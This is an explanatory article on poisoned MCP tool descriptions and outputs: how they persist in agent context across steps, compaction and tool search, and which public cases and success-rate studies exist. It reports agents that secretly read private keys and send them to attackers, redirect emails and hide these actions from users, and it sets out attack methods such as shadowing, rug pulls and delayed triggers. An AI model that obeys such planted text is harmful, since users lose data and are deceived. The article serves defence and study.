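# How poisoned tool descriptions keep shaping agent behavior over long sessions

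## What is a poisoned tool description?

A poisoned tool description is a piece of software documentation with instructions to an AI model hidden in it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading what they return. It relies on a short text from each tool's provider to know what the tool does. An attacker who controls that text can use it to give the agent orders, which the user will often never see. This is usually called tool poisoning, a name that comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a disclosure by Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents.

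### Agents, context and steps

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that finds tool calls in the model's output, runs them and feeds the results back. The model chooses the tool and fills in the details of each call.

At any moment, the model has only its context to work from. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into it: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's query, the available tools with their descriptions, and the history of tool calls and results so far. A tool description is therefore part of the same text as the user's own words, and the program supplies that text to the model again at every call.

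Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the weather in New York and email it to a colleague. The agent calls a weather tool, reads the forecast, calls an email tool, and reports that it sent the email. A step is one model call and the tool call that follows it, so this job takes two steps and a closing reply. A request is one user message and everything the agent does to answer it. A session is a series of requests that share one history, so if the user sends a second message in the same conversation, a new request begins in the same session.

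Papers use these terms differently. Zhou and colleagues call a step a "round". *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "interaction" for the whole run that one user query sets off, which is a request in the sense above. In *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a "step" includes a user instruction, a tool call, its result and a reply to the user, so it is closer to a request than to a step as defined here. *AgentLAB* measures the length of an attack in "turns". *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the usage here, with "execution steps" inside a bounded "session". These differences make it hard to compare how long attacks last across papers. A 20-round test by Zhou and colleagues may be a single request, while the main test in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* has only two interactions, but each can contain many steps.

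### How an agent gets its tools

Many developers now plug in tools that other people run instead of writing every tool themselves. The common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). In a July 2026 release announcement, the project's maintainers said its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

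Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in the standard. The host is the application the user works with, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and may run on the user's own machine or on a stranger's. The client is a connector inside the host that links it to a server. The host creates one client per server, and each client communicates only with that server. The designers wanted to prevent servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another, so the full history stays with the host. The host also combines what arrives from all the clients into one context.

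The client sends a message named `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. Its definition has a name (`get_weather`), a title for display to people, and a description, "Get current weather information for a location". It also has an input schema, a machine-readable list of the parameters that the tool takes. The only parameter in this example is the location, which has its own short description, "City name or zip code". A provider may add a schema for the output and annotations about how the tool behaves. The specification requires clients to distrust those annotations unless they trust the server.

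The second exchange begins when the model picks the tool. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The host adds that line to the history, and the next step starts.

The Model Context Protocol standard defines these messages but little of what happens around them. The project lets each application's developers decide how to use the model and manage the context, though it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The host's developers also decide how much of a tool description users can read.

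The session that matters for poisoned text is the history that the host keeps. Earlier versions of MCP also used the word "session" for a lasting connection between client and server. The July 2026 version removed those sessions, and every message to a server now stands alone. That change affects only how client and server communicate, so a host can still keep a very long history.

### From ordinary descriptions to poisoned ones

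*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 MCP tools, all of which had descriptions. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and just 7% contained any security guidance. The parameter descriptions were more detailed, and about 77% of them set operational constraints, such as the form an input must take.

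Tool descriptions normally contain rules and directions, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification encourages them. For example, if a shopping tool creates baskets that expire after a day without use, the MCP guidance is to say so in the tool's description, so that the model can take it into account before creating one. Microsoft (2026) describes the field as the text an agent reads to decide how and when to call a tool. A model that disregarded directions in tool descriptions would be bad at using tools. Poisoned descriptions are difficult to deal with because they look like legitimate ones and appear in the same field, but are written by someone with other aims.

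Such attacks are a form of prompt injection, which Xie and colleagues define as an attack in which a model follows instructions buried in the content it processes and so departs from its intended task. An attacker can inject instructions directly, by typing them in as the user, or indirectly, by planting them in something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a document. Trusted instructions and untrusted content both reach the model as text in one context, and Zhou and colleagues trace the weakness to models' difficulty in telling them apart.

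Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the tool itself carries the injected instructions. Invariant Labs used the term for instructions in tool descriptions that the model can see and the user cannot. Later authors widened it; Zhou and colleagues, for example, also include instructions in the content that a tool returns. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the danger exists whenever people give tools to a language model that may encounter untrusted text, so it is not specific to MCP. But MCP makes the problem more pressing by making it routine to connect a model to text written by strangers.

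A provider's words can enter the context in three places, as Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, lay out:

- The description of the tool comes in with the tool list. The model draws on it while planning what to do. The protocol puts no limit on its length or content.
- The notes on parameters arrive at the same moment, inside the input schema, and come into play when the model fills in the arguments of a call.
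- The output enters only after the agent has called the tool, and the model reads it when working out what to do next.

The model sees the first two before it starts on the user's task. It sees poisoned output only after calling a tool, but the attacker doesn't need to own that tool. For example, a legitimate tool that fetches web pages will return whatever somebody has written on them.

### What Invariant Labs showed in April 2025

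Invariant Labs published its disclosure on 1 April 2025. Its researchers had built a small MCP server with one tool, which added two numbers, and connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool did add numbers, and only its description was poisoned.

The user saw a tool for addition, but its full description, which the model could read, also contained instructions after the line about adding. These directed the model to read private files on the user's machine, include their contents in the call, and not mention doing so. Cursor showed a confirmation box before running the tool, but the box shortened the tool's name and, even when expanded, didn't show the full contents of the call. The agent followed the instructions, reading a secret key for logging in to remote computers and a configuration file of a kind that often stores passwords for other services. It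 sent both to the server while explaining arithmetic to the user.

No software had malfunctioned. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the disclosure, stressed in a separate account that nobody had injected or executed any code; the model had followed its prompt, and the client had passed on the result. The user had given consent, but only to adding numbers.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack but did not report how often the agent obeyed. It named Anthropic and OpenAI among the exposed providers, but both of its published experiments used the code editor Cursor. Three weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits reported similar behavior in other programs, including Claude's desktop application, so a quirk of Cursor is an unlikely explanation. In its disclosure, Invariant Labs also warned of what it called rug pulls, in which a provider changes a tool's description after the user has approved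 it.

### Why a poisoned tool need not be called

In the second, more surprising experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers at once: a trustworthy one with a tool for sending email, and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description again contained hidden instructions, but this time they concerned the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a particular recipient, it addressed the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not need to call the adding tool for this to happen. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, and noted that the log shown to the user might list only trusted tools.

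The attack works because the host combines content from all the servers into one context. MCP keeps the servers' connections separate, so the malicious server cannot read the email server's traffic or send anything to it. But Beurer-Kellner observed that most clients join all the tool descriptions into a single prompt. When the model composes an email, that prompt includes the email tool's description and anything other providers have written about email. The model can easily miss or disregard the fact that one provider's description has no authority over another provider's tool.

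*Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains how a poisoned tool description can get past user consent, MCP's main safeguard. The user approves a tool before it runs, but the description enters the model's context earlier, as soon as the client has connected and fetched the tool list. The malicious server then needs no channel to the other servers, since the model can relay its instructions and do the harm through tools that the user has good reason to approve. To catch this, the user has to notice that something is wrong with a call to a trusted tool. Trail of Bits doubted that people would, because they tend to consult an assistant on matters at the edge of their own knowledge.

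### Measuring success

To learn how often such attacks work, researchers run an agent many times against planted instructions and compute the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli tried 45 poisoning scenarios on 18 models across 12 software set-ups and counted 2,113 successes in 9,215 valid runs:

2,113 ÷ 9,215 = 22.9%

Such a rate is an average over the models and attacks the testers chose, so it is not the chance that a particular person's agent will go wrong. It also depends on how testers count runs that end in errors. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded 237 such runs. The rate would have been 22.4% if they had counted them all as failed attacks, and 24.9% if they had counted them all as successful.

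More importantly, the studies define success differently. Shaikh and Montaruli count a run as a success once the agent issues a call that serves the attack or the attacker's server logs a contact. They verified that the planted secret had reached that server in only 255 runs, 2.8% of the valid ones, partly because many of the malicious tools in their test recorded the call and transmitted nothing. Li and colleagues judge each run by fixed rules that require the agent to take the harmful actions in the right order and with the right details, such as the attacker's address.

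Zhou and colleagues use a less demanding criterion for success but examine timing more closely. Their planted instruction is meant to take effect under a specific trigger condition, and a run counts as a success if the agent calls the malicious tool at the step where that condition arises. They compute a separate success rate for each step of a long task, using 20 runs per step, so one different outcome changes a rate by five percentage points.

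## Why does the text stay in play after the first step?

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the host has to send it the whole record of earlier steps each time. Any poisoned text in that record is sent again too, which means the attacker only has to insert it once.

### How the context grows

Zhou and colleagues describe the process in symbols. At step t the model works from a context Cₜ, which holds the instructions, the tool definitions and the history so far. From Cₜ the model produces a response that contains its reasoning and a tool call aₜ. The tool returns an output oₜ, and the context for the next step is:

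Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {(aₜ, oₜ)}

The next context is the present context plus the latest tool call and its output. Because this rule only adds text, anything that enters at step 1 or step 7 is still there at step 30 unless a separate mechanism removes it.

The formula simplifies what real hosts do. They keep the text in order, normally with the tool definitions near the start and new outputs at the end. Many also keep the reasoning and remarks the model writes between calls, which the formula leaves out. But a tool provider's words do enter the context much as the formula describes. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, agent frameworks (the libraries that developers build agents with) insert tool descriptions into the context word for word and append tool outputs to the conversation without validating them.

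### Descriptions come with every call

The host may fetch a tool list from a server only once, but it supplies the descriptions every time it calls the model. For example, a harmless agent with 40 tools and a 200-token description for each has 8,000 tokens of descriptions (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the system prompt and the user's request take up another 2,000 tokens, and each tool call and its output add 1,500, then the context at step t of a 30-step job is 10,000 + 1,500 × (t − 1) tokens long.

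| Step | Context in tokens | Share of all 40 descriptions | Share of one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 23,500 | 34% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 38,500 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 53,500 | 15% | 0.4% |

The model receives every description 30 times, including those of tools it never calls. Over the whole job, the descriptions add up to 240,000 tokens, about a quarter of everything the model reads. Their share of each new context falls, though, because the history after them keeps growing.

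Real tool lists can be much longer. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts a typical five-server setup at about 55,000 tokens of definitions. If the other numbers stayed the same, a list of that size would still fill more than half of the context at step 30.

Model providers reduce this repeated computation with prompt caching, which stores the processed form of a context's opening and reuses it as long as the opening stays the same. The cached text is still part of the model's input. Caching also gives developers a reason not to change the opening, where the tool definitions usually are.

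### Outputs stay in the history

If the agent in the example fetches a poisoned web page at step 3, the model receives that page in all 27 remaining calls, from step 4 to step 30. If the user sends a second request in the same session, the calls for that request include the page too.

The text may also persist after the user closes the program. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, points out that most clients save their chats, including tool results, so reopening a conversation puts the old results back in the model's context. Alexander was discussing useful results, such as a shopping basket's identifier, but anything else a tool has returned comes back too.

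The agent's tool calls stay in the history as well. If the agent copies an address from the poisoned page into an email, that address appears in the history twice, in the page and in the call that sent the email.

### The model repeats what it read

Models often restate what they have found before they act on it. If the restatement includes a planted instruction, the history now holds a second copy in the model's own words. That copy remains even if the provider cleans up the poisoned description and the host fetches the new version.

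How long the reasoning stays in context depends on the model and the developer's settings. Anthropic's API returns reasoning in "thinking blocks", and some Claude models keep all of them by default. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that clears older blocks and, by default, keeps only those from the latest turn. Tool results don't start a new turn, so a turn lasts until the user next writes something. If an agent takes 30 steps to complete a single request, the option would clear none of the reasoning from that request.

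The model may also repeat poisoned text when it writes a summary of the session.

### What clearing and compaction remove

Long sessions eventually run out of room. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the software company's guide to its agent, warns that the system prompt, tool definitions and full message history all count against the model's limit, and that a session stalls once a request no longer fits. The two main remedies are for the host or model provider to delete old tool outputs or to replace old history with a summary, which is called compaction. Both are meant to save space and keep the model focused, so any protection against poisoned text is a side effect. A later section covers how much protection a fresh context gives.

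Clearing is the simpler of the two. By default, Anthropic's version starts once the context passes 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest tool outputs first, keeps the three most recent, and replaces each removed output with a placeholder. The tool calls stay, including everything the model wrote in them, unless the developer chooses to clear them too. Developers can also exempt particular tools from clearing. In a 100-turn web search test, Anthropic found that clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks where they would otherwise have run out of context.

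The 30-step job above ends at 53,500 tokens, well below the threshold. If it continued at the same rate, clearing would start at step 62. By then the model would have received the poisoned page from step 3 in 58 calls.

Some developers clear tool outputs and also give the model a memory tool. With this setup, Anthropic's system warns the model to save anything important to files as the context nears the clearing threshold, so material from a tool output can remain in those files after the output is cleared.

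Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, when compaction runs automatically at a set length, the system drops every message before the summary and the model continues from there. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand.

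Summarizing the session removes the original wording of a poisoned output but may keep its content. Under the default summary prompt in Anthropic's software kit, the model should include technical constraints, decisions and the reasons for them, next steps, and details about the user's preferences. A planted instruction that the model mistook for a genuine requirement would fit several of these categories. In Anthropic's example, the summary also comes back as a message from the model, so text that came from a stranger's tool would no longer be labeled as tool output.

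Later compactions don't necessarily remove the text. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can also compact a session by summarizing it. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, when Inspect compacts a second time, it looks for an existing summary and summarizes only what came after it, so anything in the first summary isn't filtered again.

Tool definitions usually survive both clearing and compaction. Anthropic's procedures work on the messages, while the developer sends the definitions in a separate list with every request, so a poisoned description is back in the context at the first call after a compaction. OpenAI likewise tells developers to supply the tools in that list again whenever a turn needs them. It also lets developers add tools mid-conversation. Automatic compaction saves the definitions of those tools inside the compacted item, where they survive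 any number of further compactions. If the developer instead explicitly triggers compaction in a request, those definitions are lost and the developer has to supply them again. The compacted item is encrypted, so a developer can't check it for poisoned descriptions.

Compaction can even increase the share of the context that tool descriptions take up. In the worked example, the descriptions would make up about 8% of the context just before a compaction at step 62, and more than 60% once a 2,500-token summary replaced the history.

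### Loading descriptions only when needed

Many agents no longer load all the tool descriptions at the start. In Anthropic's description of tool search, the developer still sends every definition with every request, but the system withholds most of them from the model. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others that it uses often. When it needs another tool, it searches the catalog, and the system adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the conversation, up to five by default. Anthropic says this usually cuts the tokens used by definitions by over 85%. It also reports that models choose tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

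Agents now commonly load tool descriptions only when needed. Anthropic's software kit for building agents uses tool search by default, but loads all descriptions up front for models and platforms that don't support it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with only the names of its MCP tools by default.

On-demand loading matters most for shadowing, which needs the poisoned description in the context but no call to its tool. With up-front loading, connecting the server is enough to put the description there. With tool search, the description stays out of the context until a search returns it, and in many sessions no search will. The protection is partial because the provider writes the names, descriptions and parameter notes that the search matches on. Zhou and colleagues cite ToolHijacker, earlier work that attacked this kind of retrieval.

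Once a search has found a tool, the tool's description behaves much like a tool output. The system expands it again in later turns so that the model doesn't have to repeat the search. If a search at step 12 of the example brings in a poisoned description, the model receives it in the 18 calls that follow, compared with all 30 if it were loaded up front. A description found by search can also drop out of the context later, which one loaded up front normally can't. Anthropic's kit for building agents keeps a discovered tool available until compaction reaches the messages in which the agent found it. After that, the agent has to search again.

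### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, but this doesn't shorten the time poisoned text has to act, because sessions seldom matched conversations. Alexander, who proposed the removal, found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it across all the user's chats. Almost no client resumed an old session.

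Before the revision, a server could change its tool list during a session. A database server, for example, might reveal more tools once the agent had connected to a database. Under the revised Model Context Protocol specification, the list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. It may still vary with the caller's permissions and change over time, so the new rules don't prevent rug pulls.

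Each list also comes with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh, five minutes in the specification's example. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this period a hint, not a guarantee. The server may change its tools sooner, and a client that cannot reach the server may keep using the old list. Clients can also ignore the hint. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit for building servers marks every list as out of date on arrival unless the developer chooses otherwise. A server can also notify clients that its list has changed, but only those that have asked for such notices (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

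One aim of these changes was to help agents that start subagents to do part of a job. Previously, each subagent had to fetch every server's list itself. Now the main agent can fetch each list once and pass it on. This saves a lot of traffic, but a description that was poisoned when the main agent fetched it can reach every subagent without further contact with the server.

Now that sessions are gone, servers that need to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, return an identifier that the model has to repeat in later calls. Alexander therefore makes the client responsible for preserving these identifiers through compaction. This gives clients a new reason to carry parts of old tool outputs forward, but they can't easily tell in advance which parts to keep.

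### Presence and influence

A poisoned text is present at step t if it appears anywhere in the context Cₜ. Anyone with a readable log can check this by searching for the text. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what the model would have done without the text. To measure it, a researcher has to run the agent many times from the same context, with and without the poisoned text, and compare how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

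A poisoned description can stay in the context and have little effect. Zhou and colleagues kept one there throughout a 20-step task, and for most of their models it had almost no effect at the later steps. A poisoned text can also influence an agent after it has been removed from the context. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned page at step 3 and puts the attacker's address into its plan at step 5. The host clears the page at step 62, and at step 70 the agent sends a file to that address. A search of the context at step 70 for the page's wording would find nothing.

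## Which attacks have been made public?

In the attacks made public, an agent may do harm a step or two after it reads poisoned text, or only when the user next makes a certain kind of request. Some attackers hold back the poisoned text until the user has approved a harmless version of the tool.

The cases also differ in what they establish. A demonstration, in which researchers attack a system they set up themselves, shows only that the attack can work. A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that someone has found in a product people use and reported to its maker. It exposes users, but perhaps nobody has exploited it. An incident involves people who never agreed to a test. Nearly all the public cases of tool poisoning are demonstrations or vulnerabilities.

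### Harm within a step or two

*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), from the security firm CyberArk, describes one of the quickest attacks, which uses a calculator tool with a clean description. The agent calls the tool to add two numbers. Instead of a sum, the tool returns what looks like an error message asking for the contents of a private file. The agent reads the file with another server's tool, then calls the calculator again with the contents included. The calculator now returns the correct sum, which the user sees, and the attacker has the file two steps after the poisoned output arrived.

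In a second version, the tool looks up the weather. Its code on the user's machine is harmless and passes on what a remote server returns. That server can return normal results while developers are testing the tool and send the false error only later, so a review of the description and the code would find nothing. Kosman suggests watching instead for tools that ask for information and for agents that make unexpected calls right after an error.

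Kosman also used Cursor, the code editor in Invariant Labs' first disclosure, to test whether other parts of a tool's definition could carry instructions. Cursor rejected a definition with a poisoned data type as invalid. When the instruction was in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow it, but Cursor refused the resulting call because it contained an unknown parameter. The attack worked when the instruction was in an extra field that the tool didn't use, and when it was in the name of a parameter. The MCP specification doesn't require clients to have format checks as strict as those that stopped the first two attempts. Kosman doesn't report success rates or a fix from Cursor's developers.

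In a more recent laboratory study, *A2M*, Gao (2026) used a malicious tool's description to get agents to call it, then used its outputs to steer them. The attack usually worked on the model used to develop it, but much less often on four others.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a vulnerability that researchers disclosed in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams. An attacker could hide instructions in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. When a developer asked an agent to review the change, the hidden text reached the agent through Microsoft's server, the only one the developer had approved. The agent could then use the developer's permissions to access sensitive information without the developer knowing.

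The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026, instructions to agents appeared in the outputs of Alibaba Cloud's live service. A developer had an agent run ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool. The tool doesn't use MCP, but an agent reads its output like any other tool output. After about an hour, many of the calls began to fail, and some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent. The text asked for information the queries didn't need: the user's login name and public IP address, the agent's model, its task and operating instructions, and the tools it could use.

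The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but this explanation is incomplete because the developer could get the same text with a single request, as long as it carried the official tool's identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behavior. This was an incident because the text went to a paying customer's agent outside any test, but the provider itself sent it, and the only known harm is failed queries.

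### Harm when a trigger condition is met

A planted instruction can also stay inactive until a particular moment in the session. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a poisoned tool description that instructs the model to wait for a common phrase the user is likely to type eventually. When the phrase appears, the agent sends the attacker the conversation so far. Before then, the tool seems ordinary and nothing looks wrong to the user.

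Waiting lets the attacker collect more of the conversation. If the trigger phrase appears in the user's twentieth message, the attacker gets all twenty messages and the replies between them, whereas an immediate attack would get only the first message. Trail of Bits points out that the attack can also wait for sensitive data to appear, so the attacker receives fewer useless messages.

The delay also works with poisoned outputs. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test from April in which the attacker needs only the target's phone number. The user has connected Cursor to a trustworthy MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The attacker sends the user a message, and when the agent lists the user's chats, the output includes that message. It contains instructions about sending messages, which have no effect until the agent sends one for the user. The agent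 then redirects that message to the attacker and includes information about the user's contacts.

Invariant Labs found it harder to attack through a tool's output than through its description, and its researchers had to reshape the injected text to fit the surrounding output. They suggested that developers may have trained models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and that outputs are less prominent in the context. They did not test either explanation.

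### Harm after an approved tool changes

A rug pull is a change to a tool's description or behavior after the user has approved it. The user typically approves a tool once, but the host later fetches the tool list again, and developers release new versions of the software. Unless the host compares the new version with the approved one, the old approval covers whatever the provider now sends.

The main experiment in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp post is a rug pull. The researchers connected an agent to the trustworthy WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a trivia tool. At installation, the user saw a harmless description of the tool and approved it. The second time the researchers' server started, it supplied a different description under the same tool name, with hidden instructions about WhatsApp. Some clients showed users the initial description but did not tell them when it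 changed.

The attack did harm only when the user asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The agent then sent the message to the attacker instead, together with the chat history already in its context, without ever calling the trivia tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the stolen text was out of view unless the user scrolled sideways. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because that code only supplied a description and the data left through WhatsApp.

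A server like this can also show the poisoned description only for a short period or only to certain users, which makes the attack hard to trace. Someone who checks the server a day later may find only the harmless version. Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on its own setup and did not report a fix.

Microsoft published a business version of the same attack in June 2026. A finance team connects the agent that handles its supplier invoices to an outside service that validates bank details. The team's service owner approves the service, but nobody does a separate security review. A developer at the service later adds hidden instructions to the tool's description without changing the tool's name or visible summary. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and attaches a summary of them to its call to the service. The service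 returns a plausible answer and keeps the invoice data.

The Hacker News (2026) notes that the invoice case illustrates a pattern and does not describe a named victim, but Microsoft says such techniques were "observed in 2026" against a growing range of business agents. This is the most direct claim that attackers have poisoned tool descriptions outside the laboratory, but Microsoft gives no numbers, dates or outcomes and says it does not disclose details of affected organizations. It reports no fix to its Copilot software because it does not regard the pattern as a flaw there. It advises reviewing a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

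Cursor had a related weakness, described in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report from the security firm Check Point (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). A project can contain a configuration file with the command that starts each MCP server, and teams often share this file through a common code repository. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once, but it tied the approval to the entry's name. Anyone able to edit the shared file could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a different command under the same name. Every time the colleague opened the project, Cursor would run the new command without asking. In a test, the researchers used this to gain lasting remote access to the victim's machine.

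Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor's developers released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, makes Cursor ask for approval again. Cursor later acknowledged the flaw in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, attackers had not exploited it before the disclosure.

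In this attack, Cursor runs the command itself, so the attacker doesn't need to influence the model. The fix that Charikov and colleagues describe covers only changes to the configuration file, which stays the same when a server changes the tool descriptions it sends, as the trivia server did. Detecting those changes requires a separate check on the tool definitions, such as pinning.

### Harm to real users

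None of these reports identifies a user who lost data or money because an agent followed poisoned text. Such losses may have gone unnoticed. In Microsoft's example, the agent stays within its normal permissions, the analyst gets a sensible answer, and the default settings may not raise an alert. But in the attacks with public evidence of victims, the attackers did not rely on manipulating a model with text.

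The package postmark-mcp is the clearest contrast with a poisoned description, because the attack was in its code. The security firm Koi found it in September 2025 on npm, a public library of software packages, and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Its developer had copied the official MCP server of Postmark, an email delivery service, and published the copy under the same name. Users installed it so that their agents could send email, and for fifteen versions it did only that. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

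This was also a rug pull, but the change was in the tool's code. The agent sent the emails that users had asked for, and the tool reported success. The model could not see that an extra copy was sent, so even a model that never followed planted instructions would have leaked just as much. The tool's description did not have to change either, so comparing it with the approved version would have found nothing.

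ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, though Koi's account suggests that a tool like this can earn trust over months.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of them were in active use, each by an organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

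1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organizations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day, and 300 × 50 = 15,000

Paubox reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total before it disappeared, which would mean the weekly figure covers nearly all of its downloads. Using the total instead would raise the estimate only to about 330 organizations. The main weakness is the assumption that a fifth of downloads correspond to organizations. Koi offers no evidence for it and calls its own figures a guess.

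Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but existing copies kept running. Postmark had no flaw of its own to fix. It said it had no connection with the package and told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

A second group of malicious servers became public in late November 2026. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) covers a report by the security firm Apiiro on two servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders. Users had to find one on the code-sharing site GitHub, download it and connect their agent to it. The attackers had manipulated GitHub's search results, and one of their projects came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the malware ran as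 soon as the agent started the server, before the first tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would not have prevented it from running.

When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, one part of the malware replaces it with one of the attackers' addresses. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, not counting transfers among their own wallets. The money can't all be attributed to the fake servers, because researchers had linked the same operation to an earlier malware campaign. Apiiro did not publish a count of victims.

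The harm is easier to count at Mittwald, a German web host, where an attacker compromised 56 customer projects, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). The company offered an MCP server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. The attacker found a flaw in the server and read the tokens that kept its users logged in. A stolen token gives access to an account without its password, so the attacker did not need a poisoned description. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of log entries.

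## How often do agents obey a poisoned description?

Shaikh and Montaruli found a 22.9% success rate across models, some of which almost never obeyed planted instructions while others obeyed about half the time. Each run covered a single user request.

### How the test worked

For each run, the researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers and gave it an ordinary request. The legitimate server offered five working tools for handling files and exchanging data with web addresses. The malicious server supplied the poisoned text. They planted a secret in a shared folder, and a separate server recorded any message that reached the attacker's address.

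The researchers tried every combination of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios between 22 and 24 July 2026:

12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720

One of the 12 was a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface with no framework on top. The researchers skipped 268 combinations, mostly because four frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. Excluding those and the runs that ended in errors left 9,215 valid runs.

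In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the attack was a direct instruction in a tool's description. Agents obeyed in 1,460 of the 5,359 runs of these scenarios, or 27.2%, which is the study's closest figure to a rate for poisoned descriptions alone. The other 19 scenarios covered attacks through tool outputs, annotations, stored memory and several other routes.

Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the 2,113 successful attacks by the strongest evidence of harm in each run:

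| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A message reached the attacker's address without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The 2.8% probably understates what a real attacker would have obtained. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs with no recorded message, the agent had put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Unlike these test tools, a real attacker's tool could have forwarded whatever it received. But the 22.9% overstates theft, because in 290 runs the agent read a planted file but sent nothing.

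### Differences between models

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
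| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models obeyed poisoned descriptions much less often than older ones, which fits Anthropic's own report that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. But Mistral's Large 3 obeyed about twice as often as Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause of these differences is how much each provider invests in training its models to resist, though they can't rule out differences in how the models process text.

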